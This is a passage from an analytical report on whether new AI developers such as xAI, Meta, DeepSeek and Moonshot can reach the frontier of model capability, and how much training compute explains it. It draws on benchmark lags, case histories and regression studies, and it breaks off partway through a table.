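| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | Probably the same base model as Grok 4.5 | Level with GPT-5.6 Sol, behind two Anthropic models | 2 months (Artificial Analysis); 6 months (ECI) |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | New base model | Mixed results in SpaceX's own tests | – |

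### What drove the comeback

SpaceX changed both the size of the base model and the data in Grok 4.5, so outsiders can't cleanly separate their effects. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) found that the share of factual questions Grok 4.5 answered correctly rose to 52%, from 35%. But when it did not know an answer, it gave a wrong one 54% of the time instead of admitting ignorance, up from 25% for Grok 4.3. Larger models commonly know more and are more confident, so both changes look like effects of size.

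Grok 4.5's strength in programming fits the Cursor data better. Grok 4.5 running in SpaceX's coding software matched GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's. Records from a coding assistant presumably show what programmers ask for and which suggestions they keep, data that is hard to collect without a popular product. SpaceX used Cursor's data before the purchase closed.

SpaceX agreed to pay more for Cursor, a coding company, than the estimated investment in the whole Memphis campus. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the campus, with 670,000 AI chips, represented $48.7 billion of investment. SpaceX was also buying customers, staff and a product, but it evidently did not think that more chips alone would fix Grok.

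Grok 4.6 gained five points in five weeks, apparently without a new base model. SpaceX trained it for longer, added AI-generated and engineering data, and used Grok 4.5 to help with fine-tuning, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Deutscher reported that for Grok 4.7, the company set harder reinforcement learning tasks and let the model work on them for longer. SpaceX had to pay for the chips and data, but it didn't have to invent these methods, which the leading developers already knew.

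More parameters were not essential either. Grok 4.6 scored nine points higher than Grok 4 on the ECI with a base model that was probably half the size. This suggests that better data and methods mattered a great deal, though Grok 4.6 may not have needed less compute, since a developer can train a smaller model on more data.

It is unclear how much staff mattered. The comeback began five months after the February reorganisation, so SpaceX evidently managed it without the co-founders who had left, though they may have done some of the groundwork.

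Compute still limited how soon xAI could reach the frontier. About fourteen months passed between the start of construction on the first Colossus and the release of Grok 4. If SpaceX trained V9 at Colossus 2, as seems likely, getting from an empty warehouse to Grok 4.5 took sixteen months. Both sites went up at record speed, and most of the time went on installing chips, running experiments and training. A newcomer that starts by building a data centre will probably need more than a year to reach the frontier, however quickly it builds.

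### Had SpaceX caught up?

Artificial Analysis wrote in August that Grok 4.6 had brought SpaceX "back to the intelligence frontier". Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* described Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as back among the elite. But it also quoted John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds: "I wouldn't say they've caught up to OpenAI or Anthropic." Axios added that the leading companies had stronger unreleased models.

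Good evidence supported the optimistic reading. Grok 4.6 did about as well as Claude Fable 5 on a test of long office projects, and the test was private, so SpaceX could not have tuned the model to its questions. Grok 4.6 finished those projects in about half as many steps as Claude Opus 5, and SpaceX charged less than half of Opus 5's price for each word the model read or wrote.

xAI was much further behind on the ECI. At the start of July, before Grok 4.5, its lag was between six and a half and eleven months. Grok 4.6 reduced it to six. On the Artificial Analysis index, Grok 4.6 was only two months behind, because the frontier had passed its score in June with Claude Fable 5. The two indexes had differed on Kimi K3 in much the same way. Grok did best on agent tasks, which counted heavily in the Artificial Analysis index that summer. Forkast noted that it trailed its rivals on pure coding.

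Newer tests mostly support Belton. Grok 4.6 scored 88% on an older test of work in a computer terminal, level with the leaders, but only 17% on a later version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6*. It scored 3% on the test of scientific research tasks where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% and the best model 63%. The comparison is a little unfair because those rivals came out after Grok 4.6, but a model that had truly caught up in August should not have done this badly on new tasks a few months later. SpaceX had reached the frontier in some kinds of work but was still months behind in others.

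### Where Grok stands in December 2026

SpaceX was already slipping before it released Grok 4.7. At the start of September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it fourth among developers, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta but ahead of Google. Google has since returned to the top three.

Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI* gave Grok 4.7 a score of 35 and Grok 4.6 a 31 in mid-November, on the harder version of the index introduced in October. Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 58 in October and Kimi K3.1 Pro 46. Grok 4.7 was also below the median of 43 for models in its price class.

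Grok 4.7 was still the newest release on 6 December. Grok 4.8 is in testing. Musk said on 10 November that it could not beat Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece. He thought Grok 5 should be able to, perhaps in another two or three months.

SpaceX also rents hardware to Anthropic, one of the companies it is trying to catch. According to 新智元, Colossus 2 now supplies Anthropic as well, under agreements covering about 325,000 Nvidia chips. If all of those chips are in Memphis, Anthropic is renting nearly half of the campus. Counting all the chips SpaceX owns would therefore overstate the compute it has for its own models.

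### How the forecasts turned out

Musk has been fairly accurate about models that were nearly finished and far too optimistic about later ones.

| Date | Musk's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Grok 3 by December, as the most powerful AI in the world | Released in February 2025, below o1 on the ECI |
| November 2025 | Grok 5 as the smartest AI on every measure, with release planned for early 2026 | Unreleased on 7 December 2026 |
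| June 2026 | Grok 4.5 close to Claude Opus, perhaps better | Two points below Claude Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis index |
| June 2026 | A new model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year | Releases in July, August and September, then none in October or November |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.7 in three to four weeks, ahead of all current models | Released after more than five weeks, with mixed results |

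Sceptics also made poor predictions. On 23 June, McIntyre wrote that Grok had "already lost its chance to compete" with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Fifteen days later, Grok 4.5 outscored every Google model on the Artificial Analysis index. Anyone who judged xAI by its released models that June would have missed V9, which had finished training a month earlier.

FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, a forecast from early 2026, has held up better. It ranked five American developers on five measures. xAI came second for compute, fourth for the quality of its models and its data, and last for talent and for using AI to speed up its own research. Its average was the worst. FutureSearch gave more weight to talent and automated research, so it predicted that Anthropic would lead at the end of the year despite ranking it last for compute and data.

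Anthropic does lead in December, and SpaceX is well behind, although the forecast for xAI would have looked wrong in August. FutureSearch's compute ranking is also open to question. It put OpenAI fourth, below xAI, but a few months earlier Ontiveros and colleagues had estimated that OpenAI had far more compute than xAI. If they were right, xAI's place behind OpenAI is less surprising, but Anthropic's lead over both is still hard to explain by differences in hardware.

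## Other entrants, with and without abundant compute

xAI had chips, money and experienced engineers all at once, so its history can't show which of them mattered most. Other entrants had a different mix. Meta owned an enormous amount of hardware when it released a model that disappointed nearly everyone, while three Chinese companies came within a few months of the frontier on far less.

### Meta's two attempts

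Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023 and had almost reached the frontier by July 2024. Llama 3.1, which it trained on about 16,000 H100s, scored 129.0 on the ECI, one point below the leader at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Llama 4 followed in April 2025, and critics widely panned it (Fortune, 2026). The larger of its two versions, Maverick, scored more than 11 points below the leader on the ECI. Part of that gap arose because Maverick was not a reasoning model. But DeepSeek had released a new version of V3 two weeks earlier that was not a reasoning model either, and it scored four points higher than Maverick. DeepSeek had far fewer chips than Meta, so a lack of hardware can't explain Llama 4's weak performance.

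Mark Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding Meta's AI effort. According to Axios, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the work. Meta also set up a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and spent billions on its staff and equipment. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) dates the start of this "ground-up overhaul" to August 2025, two months after the Scale AI deal.

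Meta released the new unit's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave it 52 points, against 18 for Llama 4 Maverick, and placed it behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. On the ECI, it was less than five months behind the frontier. Meta's return took eight months from the start of the overhaul, or ten from the Scale AI deal.

Second Thoughts' essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, from the second quarter of 2026, still saw "no obvious reason to believe" that Meta would ever build a cutting-edge general-purpose model, and blamed dysfunction and turnover among the company's leaders.

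Over the next few months Meta seemed to close in on the leaders. Artificial Analysis put it nine points behind the best model in July (*Muse Spark 1.1*, 2026) and seven behind in August (*Muse Spark 1.2*, 2026). By September the gap was four points, and Artificial Analysis announced in *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) that Meta had reached the frontier. Chen reported a gap of two points in October (*Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, 2026).

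On the harder version of the index, introduced two weeks later, however, Muse Wonder scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). The leader had scored 58 in October. Muse Wonder Full, the stronger version, cannot have scored above 50, because Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the first five places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon sixth, with 50.

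On the ECI, Meta already appeared not to be gaining on the leaders. Between April and August its best score rose by 2.6 points while the frontier rose by 3.9, and its lag at release grew from under five months to six. On this evidence, Meta recovered in one jump and then roughly kept pace. A Meta employee told Axios in August that the company still felt behind the leading laboratories in model performance and development. This is one anonymous opinion, but it fits the later scores better than Meta's claim in October to be "pushing the frontier".

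Meta had abundant compute both when it failed and when it recovered. The team, the software and the data changed most in between, so these had probably been the bottleneck. Compute may still have helped Meta afterwards. Meta trained Muse Wonder in Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt, and compared the model's scores on the kinds of task targeted in post-training with its scores on unfamiliar ones. Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than earlier Muse models would have led Meta to expect, and Meta credits the larger base model. If that is right, compute broadens a model's abilities in a way that tuning for particular tasks does not. However, Meta ran this comparison itself, and Muse Wonder still did much worse against its rivals on the harder index.

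### Three Chinese developers

The hedge fund High-Flyer set up DeepSeek in July 2023, the same month that Musk founded xAI. DeepSeek's R1 came within three points of OpenAI's o1 in January 2025. The May 2025 update of R1 scored 142.0 on the ECI, level with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older. Epoch AI estimates that the DeepSeek model took about an eighth as much compute to train as Claude.

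The compute gap with xAI is even larger. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) both scored within a point of Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that each used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 120 times as much. Epoch calls its Grok 4 estimate speculative, but even if the true figure were a tenth of that, xAI would have used about twelve times as much compute to reach a similar score four or five months sooner.

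These estimates leave out experiments. Denain and Wu found that final training took up 12.3% of Z.ai's research compute. If the same share held for the company's GLM-4.7, all the research behind that model would have taken compute equivalent to about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. This is only about half of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for the final training of GPT-5 alone.

Moonshot, which began in March 2023, took much longer than DeepSeek to come close. Its lag then shrank with each flagship release:

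| Moonshot model | Released | ECI score | Lag at release (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 140.6 | 6.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 |

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4 according to scaling01, so it probably took far more compute than the earlier Kimi models. It entered the Artificial Analysis index in third place. Artificial Analysis counted six developers with a model above 50 points that week, up from two in early June.

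SpaceX released Grok 4.6 four weeks after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Grok 4.6 scored a few points higher on the Artificial Analysis index but about one point lower on the ECI. So neither model was clearly better overall, even though Moonshot had to manage with China's limited supply of chips.

scaling01 found Kimi K3 as good as Claude Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that determine how efficiently a chip runs. This could help a company short of chips, because better kernels allow more experiments on the same hardware.

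Z.ai began in 2019 as an offshoot of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its GLM-5.1 model was less than five months behind the frontier in April 2026, but GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind in June.

### How long the Chinese developers took to match a fixed target

Most of these figures are lags, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, measured something closer to catch-up time. They divided the history of language models into three eras, chose benchmarks typical of each, and timed how long open-weight developers took to match an early leading model from that era.

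Cloutier and colleagues concluded that the catch-up time had halved with each era. DeepSeek needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the latest era, which they date from the arrival of reliable agents in late 2025, Moonshot matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months and Z.ai matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in six.

When Moonshot matched Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI already had a model that scored almost nine points higher than Opus 4.5 on the ECI, so Moonshot had not caught up with the frontier.

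The halving is a weak basis for a forecast. It rests on three eras, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the models and benchmarks themselves. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their tests, yet they preferred Fable 5 for their own work. They also measured from the leader's release of its model, which could be months after training ended. By their count, OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training. A leader that paused as soon as it finished training would also have that extra time.

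These times may also not apply to a pause. Second Thoughts argues that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Chinese progress might slow too, because Chinese developers partly follow the American ones, by training on text from their models or by concentrating on areas where those models have succeeded. A follower could still match a paused leader's last public model, but it might be much slower to go beyond it.

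### Where the Chinese developers stand now

Stanford University's AI Index concluded in April that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had largely closed, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). On the ECI, however, the best Chinese model that month scored more than seven points below the leader.

The three companies' scores diverged in October on the harder Artificial Analysis index. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash both scored 32, 14 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro and also below Anthropic's small, cheap Claude Haiku 5.5. GLM-5.3 went from six points behind the leader in September to 26 behind in October. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the leader most on broad academic questions, scoring 37% against 68%.

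A model with a low overall score can still do harm. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It derived the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

### Well-funded developers that fell short

Former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind started Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Fifteen months later, Mistral Large 2 scored only two and a half ECI points below the best model in the world. Between July 2024 and April 2026, Mistral's best score rose by 15 points while the frontier rose by 32. Mistral Medium 3.5 was sixteen months behind the frontier when it came out. Epoch AI's list does not include every Mistral model, so the lag may be somewhat shorter.

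A talented team can get close to the frontier without abundant compute, and a shortage of compute doesn't always make it fall back. Mistral, which raised far less money than the American leaders, seems to have gotten close and then fallen back. DeepSeek's lag also grew, from one month for R1 to seven and a half for DeepSeek-V3.2, although Epoch AI's estimates of the compute behind the two are almost the same. But Moonshot used about as little compute for Kimi K2.5 and was gaining on the leaders.

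Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, helped start Inflection in 2022. The company raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s, more than xAI later used for Grok-2. In March 2024 Inflection announced a model that by its own account nearly matched GPT-4, which was then a year old. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff. It is unclear how much of the cluster was running by then, so Inflection is a better example of a well-funded entrant giving up early than of one that used abundant compute and failed.

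Amazon has owned far more hardware than either of them. Second Thoughts describes Google as having almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined, which suggests that Amazon's is very large. Amazon announced its first language models in April 2023. Nova Pro, from December 2024, scored 123.9 on the ECI, below GPT-4, a model 21 months older, though the margin of error is wide enough that the two may be equal. Amazon rents much of its hardware to cloud customers and supplies Anthropic, in which it has invested billions, so the team behind Nova may have had only a small share. Epoch AI's list has no later Amazon model.

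Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines, a newer entrant, in February 2025. The company released its first two general models in July 2026. The better one scored 150.2, which put it nine months behind the frontier.

### The cases under one rule

In the table, a developer is near the frontier once it has released a model with a lag of six months or less. The lags are based on Epoch AI's September scores and the release dates it lists, except Inflection's, which is based on the company's own claim.

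The last column gives each developer's score on the harder Artificial Analysis index in October or November 2026. The best score in October was 58. For developers without such a score, the column gives the ECI lag on 1 September.

| Developer | Start | Compute | Months to first model near the frontier | Smallest lag at release (months) | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | July 2023 | About 15,000 H100s for Grok-2; 100,000 from September 2024 | 17 (Grok-2) | 2.8 (Grok 4) | 35 |
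| Meta, first attempt | February 2023 (first Llama) | About 16,000 H100s for Llama 3.1 | 17 (Llama 3.1) | 1.1 (Llama 3.1) | Restarted in 2025 |
| Meta, restart | August 2025 | Equivalent of about 1.0 million H100s at the end of 2025 | 8 (Muse Spark) | 4.6 (Muse Spark) | 44 |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 | 17 (V3) | 1.1 (R1) | 32 |
| Moonshot | March 2023 | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5 | 34 (Kimi K2.5) | 4.4 (Kimi K3) | 46 |
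| Z.ai | 2019 | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GLM-4.7 | About 80 (GLM-5.1) | 4.6 (GLM-5.1) | 32 |
| Mistral | April 2023 | Unclear, but well below the leaders' | 15 (Mistral Large 2) | 3.5 (Mistral Large 2) | 20.5 months behind |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | Unclear | Not reached | 9.2 (Inkling-Small) | 11 months behind |
| Inflection | 2022 | 22,000 H100s planned | Not reached | About 12 | Out of the race since March 2024 |
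| Amazon | April 2023 (first models) | Very large, but shared with customers | Not reached | 21 (Nova Pro) | Unclear |

The rule is easier to pass for models from late 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini had raised the frontier from 130.0 to 136.6 that September, so in December any model that scored between those numbers counted as about three months behind. Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3 both passed this way, and Microsoft's Phi-4, a small research model, would have too. Excluding Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would raise xAI's time from 17 months to 21, but DeepSeek's by only one month, because R1 followed soon after V3.

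A stricter limit of three months or less for "near the frontier" would change the results more. Only xAI, DeepSeek and Meta's first attempt would qualify, while Moonshot, Z.ai, Mistral and the rebuilt Meta laboratory would not.

### What compute seems to buy

The developers with abundant compute are spread across the whole table. Llama 4 performed poorly and Amazon did not become a leader, despite the hardware available to their developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai got within five months of the frontier with final training runs that were small by the leaders' standards. Compute on the leaders' scale therefore looks neither sufficient for reaching the frontier nor necessary for getting close to it.

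Abundant compute may matter more for closing the last few points of the gap to the frontier. Grok 4 and Llama 3.1, both from companies with large clusters, came within about a point of the best model at the time. Mistral Large 2 and R1 were two and a half to three points short, and Kimi K3 was five points short. This pattern is plausible, but five models are too few to establish it. None of the developers in the table has set a record on the ECI.

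Having compute already installed also seems to save time. xAI took 24 months from its founding to reach Grok 4, and spent much of that time obtaining and installing hardware. Meta already had chips, data and many researchers when it restarted its AI effort, and it was near the frontier within ten months. A careful leader that watches only for new companies could miss an established company that restarts and may catch up faster. Amazon and Microsoft own the hardware for a restart, although they would have to take some of it from paying customers.

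### How much the date of entry matters

Most of the quick arrivals in the table came in 2024, when the frontier was barely advancing. The best ECI score rose by less than four points in the fifteen months after GPT-4. Cloutier and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's decision to make the next versions of GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter. From September 2024 to June 2026, the best score rose by 26 points.

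xAI and DeepSeek were both near the frontier 17 months after they started. Thinking Machines released its first models 17 months after its launch as well, with a founder who knew how OpenAI worked, and was nine months behind. It is only one company, and it may not have been aiming for the frontier with its first release. But it suggests that a company founded today should expect to take longer than the 2023 entrants did.

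Keeping up in hardware has also become much more expensive. In 2023, Inflection's plan for a cluster of 22,000 H100s was one of the most ambitious in the industry. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling, that cluster would draw about 30 megawatts. Meta's Prometheus draws more than thirty times as much. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a newcomer would have to buy about six times as much capacity as two years earlier to get the same share of what is added.

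The cost of following the frontier has risen more slowly than the cost of reaching it. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek used about two and a half times as much compute to train V4-Pro in 2026 as it had to train R1, but V4-Pro was more than eight months behind the frontier at release. A newcomer willing to stay that far behind needs much less money than one trying to catch up.

### Why the cases may mislead

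Catching up looks easier than it is because the best-known newcomers are the ones that succeeded. Epoch AI's data, which allow a rough check, include 2023 models from thirteen named developers other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only four of the thirteen (Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek) also have a 2026 model in the data, and only three were less than seven months behind the frontier on 1 September.

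The other nine include Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which had government backing. Its largest model, Falcon-180B, scored 14 points below GPT-4 in September 2023, and its last model on the list dates from May 2024. Three in thirteen is still not a fair estimate of a serious newcomer's chances, because several of the thirteen never aimed for the frontier and Epoch AI may have stopped testing some that kept developing models.

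The cases also depend on one another. Chinese developers often publish their models' weights and papers about their methods, so DeepSeek's success made Moonshot's and Z.ai's more likely. The table's ten rows therefore provide fewer than ten independent tests. Each new entrant also starts with more public knowledge than the one before, which partly offsets the frontier's faster progress.

The effects of compute are hardest to separate from those of money and experienced people. xAI had the backing of Musk's other companies, DeepSeek had that of a hedge fund, and Meta could pay for its Scale AI deal with advertising revenue. Mistral, Inflection and Thinking Machines all had founders from leading laboratories. None of the successful entrants had plenty of chips but few people who knew how to use them, so these cases can't show how a government or company in that position would fare. Amazon and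 the Technology Innovation Institute may come closest to that position, and neither got near the frontier.

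## Statistical studies of how much capability compute buys

Ten cases are too few to separate the effects of chips, money and skilled staff. A regression on hundreds of models can estimate the effect of compute for a given developer and release period. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, ran one on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attributed 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. Their other results complicate the inference that a newcomer with enough chips would need little else.

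### Compute, shared progress and "secret sauce"

Every model in the data has a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Mertens and colleagues corrected the scores for random guessing. They calculated each model's training compute as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text. Their regression is

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + b × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

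The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is zero when the score is 50%. The period effect covers improvements that spread to the whole field. The developer effect covers what a company consistently does better or worse than others with the same compute, which Mertens and colleagues call the company's "secret sauce". The remainder is specific to the individual model.

They estimated b at 0.79, with a standard error of 0.19. Ten times more compute therefore adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. With ten times the compute, a model that scored 50% (odds of 1 to 1) would score about 69% (odds of 2.2 to 1). Another tenfold increase would take it to 83%.

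Progress shared across developers was worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute between the first period (ending in September 2023) and the last (starting in July 2024). Differences between developers were larger. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Even within one developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as models at the 10th.

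At the frontier, though, compute growth outweighed all of this. Mertens and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in their last. The score rose from 30% to 85%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds, while training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold by their figures. Compute contributed 2.9, more than the whole increase. Shared progress added 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta added 0.3, but GPT-4.5's inefficiency relative to other OpenAI models subtracted 1.3.

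### When a compute advantage disappears

A newcomer's effective compute is its actual compute times its efficiency. The same equation shows what happens to a newcomer that has ten times a rival's compute but uses it less well:

| Newcomer's efficiency relative to its rival's | Effective compute relative to its rival's | Newcomer's score if the rival scores 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 times | 69% |
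| One fifth | 2 times | 56% |
| One tenth | Equal | 50% |
| 1/41 | About a quarter | 38% |

The last row uses the gap between a developer's efficient and inefficient models. A newcomer can therefore lose more capability from one poor training run than it gains from a tenfold advantage in compute. Llama 4 may be an example.

The regression provides almost no evidence about whether xAI was more or less efficient than the leaders. xAI's estimated efficiency was about 13 times that of small developers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about a fifth to more than 900 times. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are similarly imprecise because the data contain few of their models.

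### How reliable is the figure for the frontier?

The 80 to 90% figure is compute's share of the gap between the best models and very small ones. Mertens and colleagues put that share at 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. Their coefficients reproduce both numbers if compute is counted from about 10¹⁸ FLOP, far below any serious model today. Counting from 10²⁵ FLOP, closer to where a well-funded newcomer starts, would reduce GPT-4.5's share to about two-thirds. Compute also explained much less of the variation between models, at 32% across the whole sample and 45% among ten major developers.

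Extra compute also helped less among large models. For the larger half of the major developers' models, b was only 0.47, so ten times more compute would raise a score from 50% to 61%.

A bigger problem is that nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute GPT-4.5 took. Mertens and colleagues used parameter and data estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which imply about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a sixtieth as much, but rates that estimate as imprecise. It has separately estimated that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At a quarter of their peak speed, those chips would have performed between 0.8 × 10²⁶ and 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The figure in the regression is therefore probably at least ten times too high. If it were 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the coefficients stayed the same, compute would contribute 1.9 of the 2.5 increase, and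 GPT-4.5 would look efficient for an OpenAI model.

Mertens and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates. DeepSeek-V3 then became the best model, with a score of 73%, and compute contributed 1.5 of a 1.8 increase over Llama 2. But they estimated that DeepSeek-V3 took about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, some sixteen times Epoch AI's estimate for R1, a model built on V3. This is probably because their formula counts all of V3's 671 billion parameters, although the model uses only about 37 billion for each token. With Epoch AI's figure, compute would explain less than a third of the increase, which would make DeepSeek-V3 one of the clearest exceptions to the main result.

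A regression that corrected these errors might find a larger benefit from each tenfold increase in compute, because overstating the compute of the largest models makes the line relating compute to scores too flat. The sample also contains less independent evidence than its size suggests, since 770 of the models are versions of 211 base models. Results on a mathematics test were broadly similar, with compute's share at the frontier at about 75% and even more variation in efficiency. Compute was probably the largest single influence on the frontier up to early 2025, but these results don't establish that its share was as high as 80 to 90%.

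### Converting compute into months

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used 38 benchmarks and the method behind the ECI. Developers tend to adopt new methods and larger clusters at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The study therefore measured the benefit of compute within three families of Llama models, because models in a family share the same algorithms and data and differ mainly in compute.

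Capability rose by about 0.39 units on the study's scale for each tenfold increase in compute, while the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. A tenfold increase in compute therefore equaled about eight months of frontier progress, or six to ten months depending on the family. It would equal roughly nine points on the ECI. Better methods at constant compute added about 0.3 units a year, slightly more than half of the frontier's pace. Mertens and colleagues found a much smaller role for methods.

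This conversion is badly wrong for some recent models. Grok 4 used roughly 120 times the compute of Kimi K2 Thinking, which implies a lead of about 19 points, but the two models were level. At the pace Ho and colleagues estimated, general progress in the four months between the releases would explain only about a twofold difference in efficiency. The rest must come from Moonshot's own methods, distillation or errors in the compute estimates.

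The pace of general progress determines how long a developer with little compute must wait. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the compute that a leader used for a particular model. It can match that model once methods have become ten times as efficient:

| Annual gain in efficiency | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 40 months |
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 6-fold (central estimate of Ho and colleagues) | 15 months |
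| 10-fold | 12 months |
| 50-fold | 7 months |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews estimates of how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls, which range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. At 10-fold a year, a newcomer with as much compute as the leader would reach a given capability about a year before a follower with a tenth as much. The gap is smaller if the follower with less compute is unusually efficient, as DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to be.

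### Methods that pay off at large scale

A single annual figure assumes that a better method helps small and large training runs equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that this is often wrong. They set out to explain an earlier estimate that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than half. All the changes together cut it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate savings.

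They then compared the transformer, the basis of nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach the lower of two performance levels, and 29 times as much to reach the higher one. Extending these trends to the training runs of 2023 gave a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold for all the methods they considered. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text made up 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. Both changes give larger efficiency gains as training runs grow.

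Suppose a method makes training five times as efficient at 10²⁴ FLOP and twenty times as efficient at 10²⁶. A developer that does the larger run uses 100 times as much compute as one that does the smaller run, but gets 400 times as much effective compute. A newcomer with large clusters gets this extra benefit from published methods on its first big run, but gains no advantage over a leader that already uses the same methods at the same scale.

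Large clusters also help a developer discover methods. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an improvement that matters at scale may look unimpressive or even harmful in a small test. A follower with few chips might therefore reject an improvement that a newcomer with many chips can test properly, although the newcomer still needs researchers who choose sensible things to test.

There is little evidence for this at the scales that matter now. Epoch AI criticises the extrapolation, which extended results from runs below 10¹⁸ FLOP by about five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives another possible explanation, which is that developers found methods that favour large runs because they were building ever larger ones. In that case, developers with few chips could look for methods that suit small runs. The success of the Chinese developers is consistent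 with this, though they may also have copied much of what they needed.

Data may matter more than model design. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using combinations of public designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and they suspect that careful filtering matters less for big models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text too. They also argue that better designs mainly helped by keeping very large training runs from breaking down. If so, a newcomer that buys a huge cluster would need to know those designs to use it for such runs.

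### Will small budgets catch up anyway?

There is also an argument that leads in compute eventually stop mattering. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compared a leader that spends 3.6 times as much on training each year with a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 every year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. They related effective compute C to a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, with the equation

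loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

No amount of compute gets the loss below 1.7, because human text is never fully predictable. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of whatever loss remains above that floor, so the absolute improvement keeps shrinking. If both developers start with 10²⁰ FLOP, the equation gives the following gaps:

| Years after the start | Leader's compute relative to the meek developer's | Gap in loss |
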